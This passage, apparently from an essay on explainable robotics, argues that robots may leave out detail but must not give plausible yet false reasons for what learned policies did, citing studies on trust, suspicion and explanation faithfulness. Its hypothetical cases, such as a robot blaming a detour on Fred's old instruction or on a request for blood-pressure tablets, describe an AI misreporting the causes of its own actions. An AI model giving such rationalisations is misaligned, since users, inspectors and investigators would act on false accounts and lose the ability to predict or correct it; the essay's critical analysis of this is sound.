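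Partial explanations have some merit. Sheh and Monteath point out that people often explain themselves this way too. If an explanation helps someone predict the robot correctly in her own kitchen, she may not care how it would do in a factory. The studies of what people want also broadly support this view. People preferred short explanations of the relevant circumstances, and in the bottle experiment the display of forces didn't help anyone much.

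But these findings mostly support leaving things out. They don't show that people are content with false reasons, because none of the studies told participants that a reason was false and asked whether they minded. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations, and usefulness ratings can measure only plausibility.

Sheh and Monteath's example shows how a plausible explanation can mislead someone who acts on it. A person asks a robot why it took the long way around a building, and it answers that Fred told it to go that way last week. Suppose Fred did say this, but the robot's navigation policy actually avoided the short route because of sunlight on a glass door. The person accepts the explanation and asks Fred to withdraw his instruction, but the robot takes the long way again the next sunny morning.

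She would also have had little reason to doubt the explanation. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey, lists "robots do not lie" and "robot knowledge is correct" among the beliefs people may hold about robots, and notes that these beliefs change as people interact with them. It adds that explanations can persuade and sometimes distract as well as inform. Sheh and Monteath concede that a user may have no way to tell a rationalisation from an explanation that comes from the actual decision process. If so, she can't decide for herself how much weight to give the explanation.

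A plausible reason can also remove useful suspicion. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch study how people respond when a robot makes an offer that seems too generous, such as a cookie together with $2. Without a sufficient explanation, people imagine hidden risks or bad intentions. In earlier studies, the robot explained that it had eaten cookies with friends, which is hard to believe of a robot. Lebrun and colleagues report that plausible explanations reduce the suspicion. Reducing it is welcome if the offer is harmless, but a plausible lie would presumably reduce it just as much.

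False explanations could damage the robot's knowledge base. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, propose that a robot should share its explanations with people, store the ones they validate, and use them to improve its behaviour. But a person who can confirm that a mug was behind the kettle can't confirm that a learned policy turned left because of the mug. If she agrees because the explanation sounds reasonable, the robot may store a false rule. Marfil and colleagues accept that the reasons for a behaviour are inaccessible when it comes from a black-box model.

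There is still no direct evidence that hiding the learned part creates misplaced trust. In the bottle experiment, people who saw only the symbolic half trusted the robot as much as those who saw both halves, as one would expect if hiding the learned part did have that effect. But the people who saw both halves may have been right to trust it that much. Rosenthal and Carter's finding also suggests that some of the extra trust may fade as people gain experience, though more slowly if they rarely see the robot fail.

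### What the listener will do with the answer

For most questions in a home, the robot can leave things out as long as it doesn't invent reasons. Danny doesn't need to hear about the navigation policy every time the robot goes to the kitchen. If he asks why it went the long way and the robot has no reason to give, saying so takes little of his time and could keep him from changing the wrong instruction.

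Homes are not always low-risk, however. If a robot brings someone the wrong tablets and explains that he asked for his blood pressure medicine, the explanation could persuade him to take them. It omits that a detector identified the bottle, possibly with low confidence. In that case the robot should say so without being asked, because the person can check the label himself.

A nuclear inspector needs more than a plausible explanation, because she will use it to predict what a robot will do in places where nobody has watched it. Sheh and Monteath warn that explanations built from outside the decision process may stop matching the system beyond the cases people have tested, and that people generally can't know where this happens without testing more cases. Such an explanation of why the rover kept away from one drum is therefore poor evidence that it will keep away from the next. If a learned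 policy controls the rover's distance from the drums, the inspector needs to know that, even if it makes her trust the rover less.

Accident investigators need the true reason for a decision more than they need an explanation that is easy to follow. Sheh and Monteath observe that investigators care enough about the decision to work through a difficult explanation, so the table of joint angles that would be useless to Danny may be what they want. They may also need to know how training produced the error. In Sheh and Monteath's example, a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A highlighted image could show which part of the turtle mattered, but investigators would also want to know what in the training data led to the mistake, because that could reveal where else the system will make it. For uses like this, Sheh and Monteath advise extreme caution with learning methods that can't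 readily provide such explanations.
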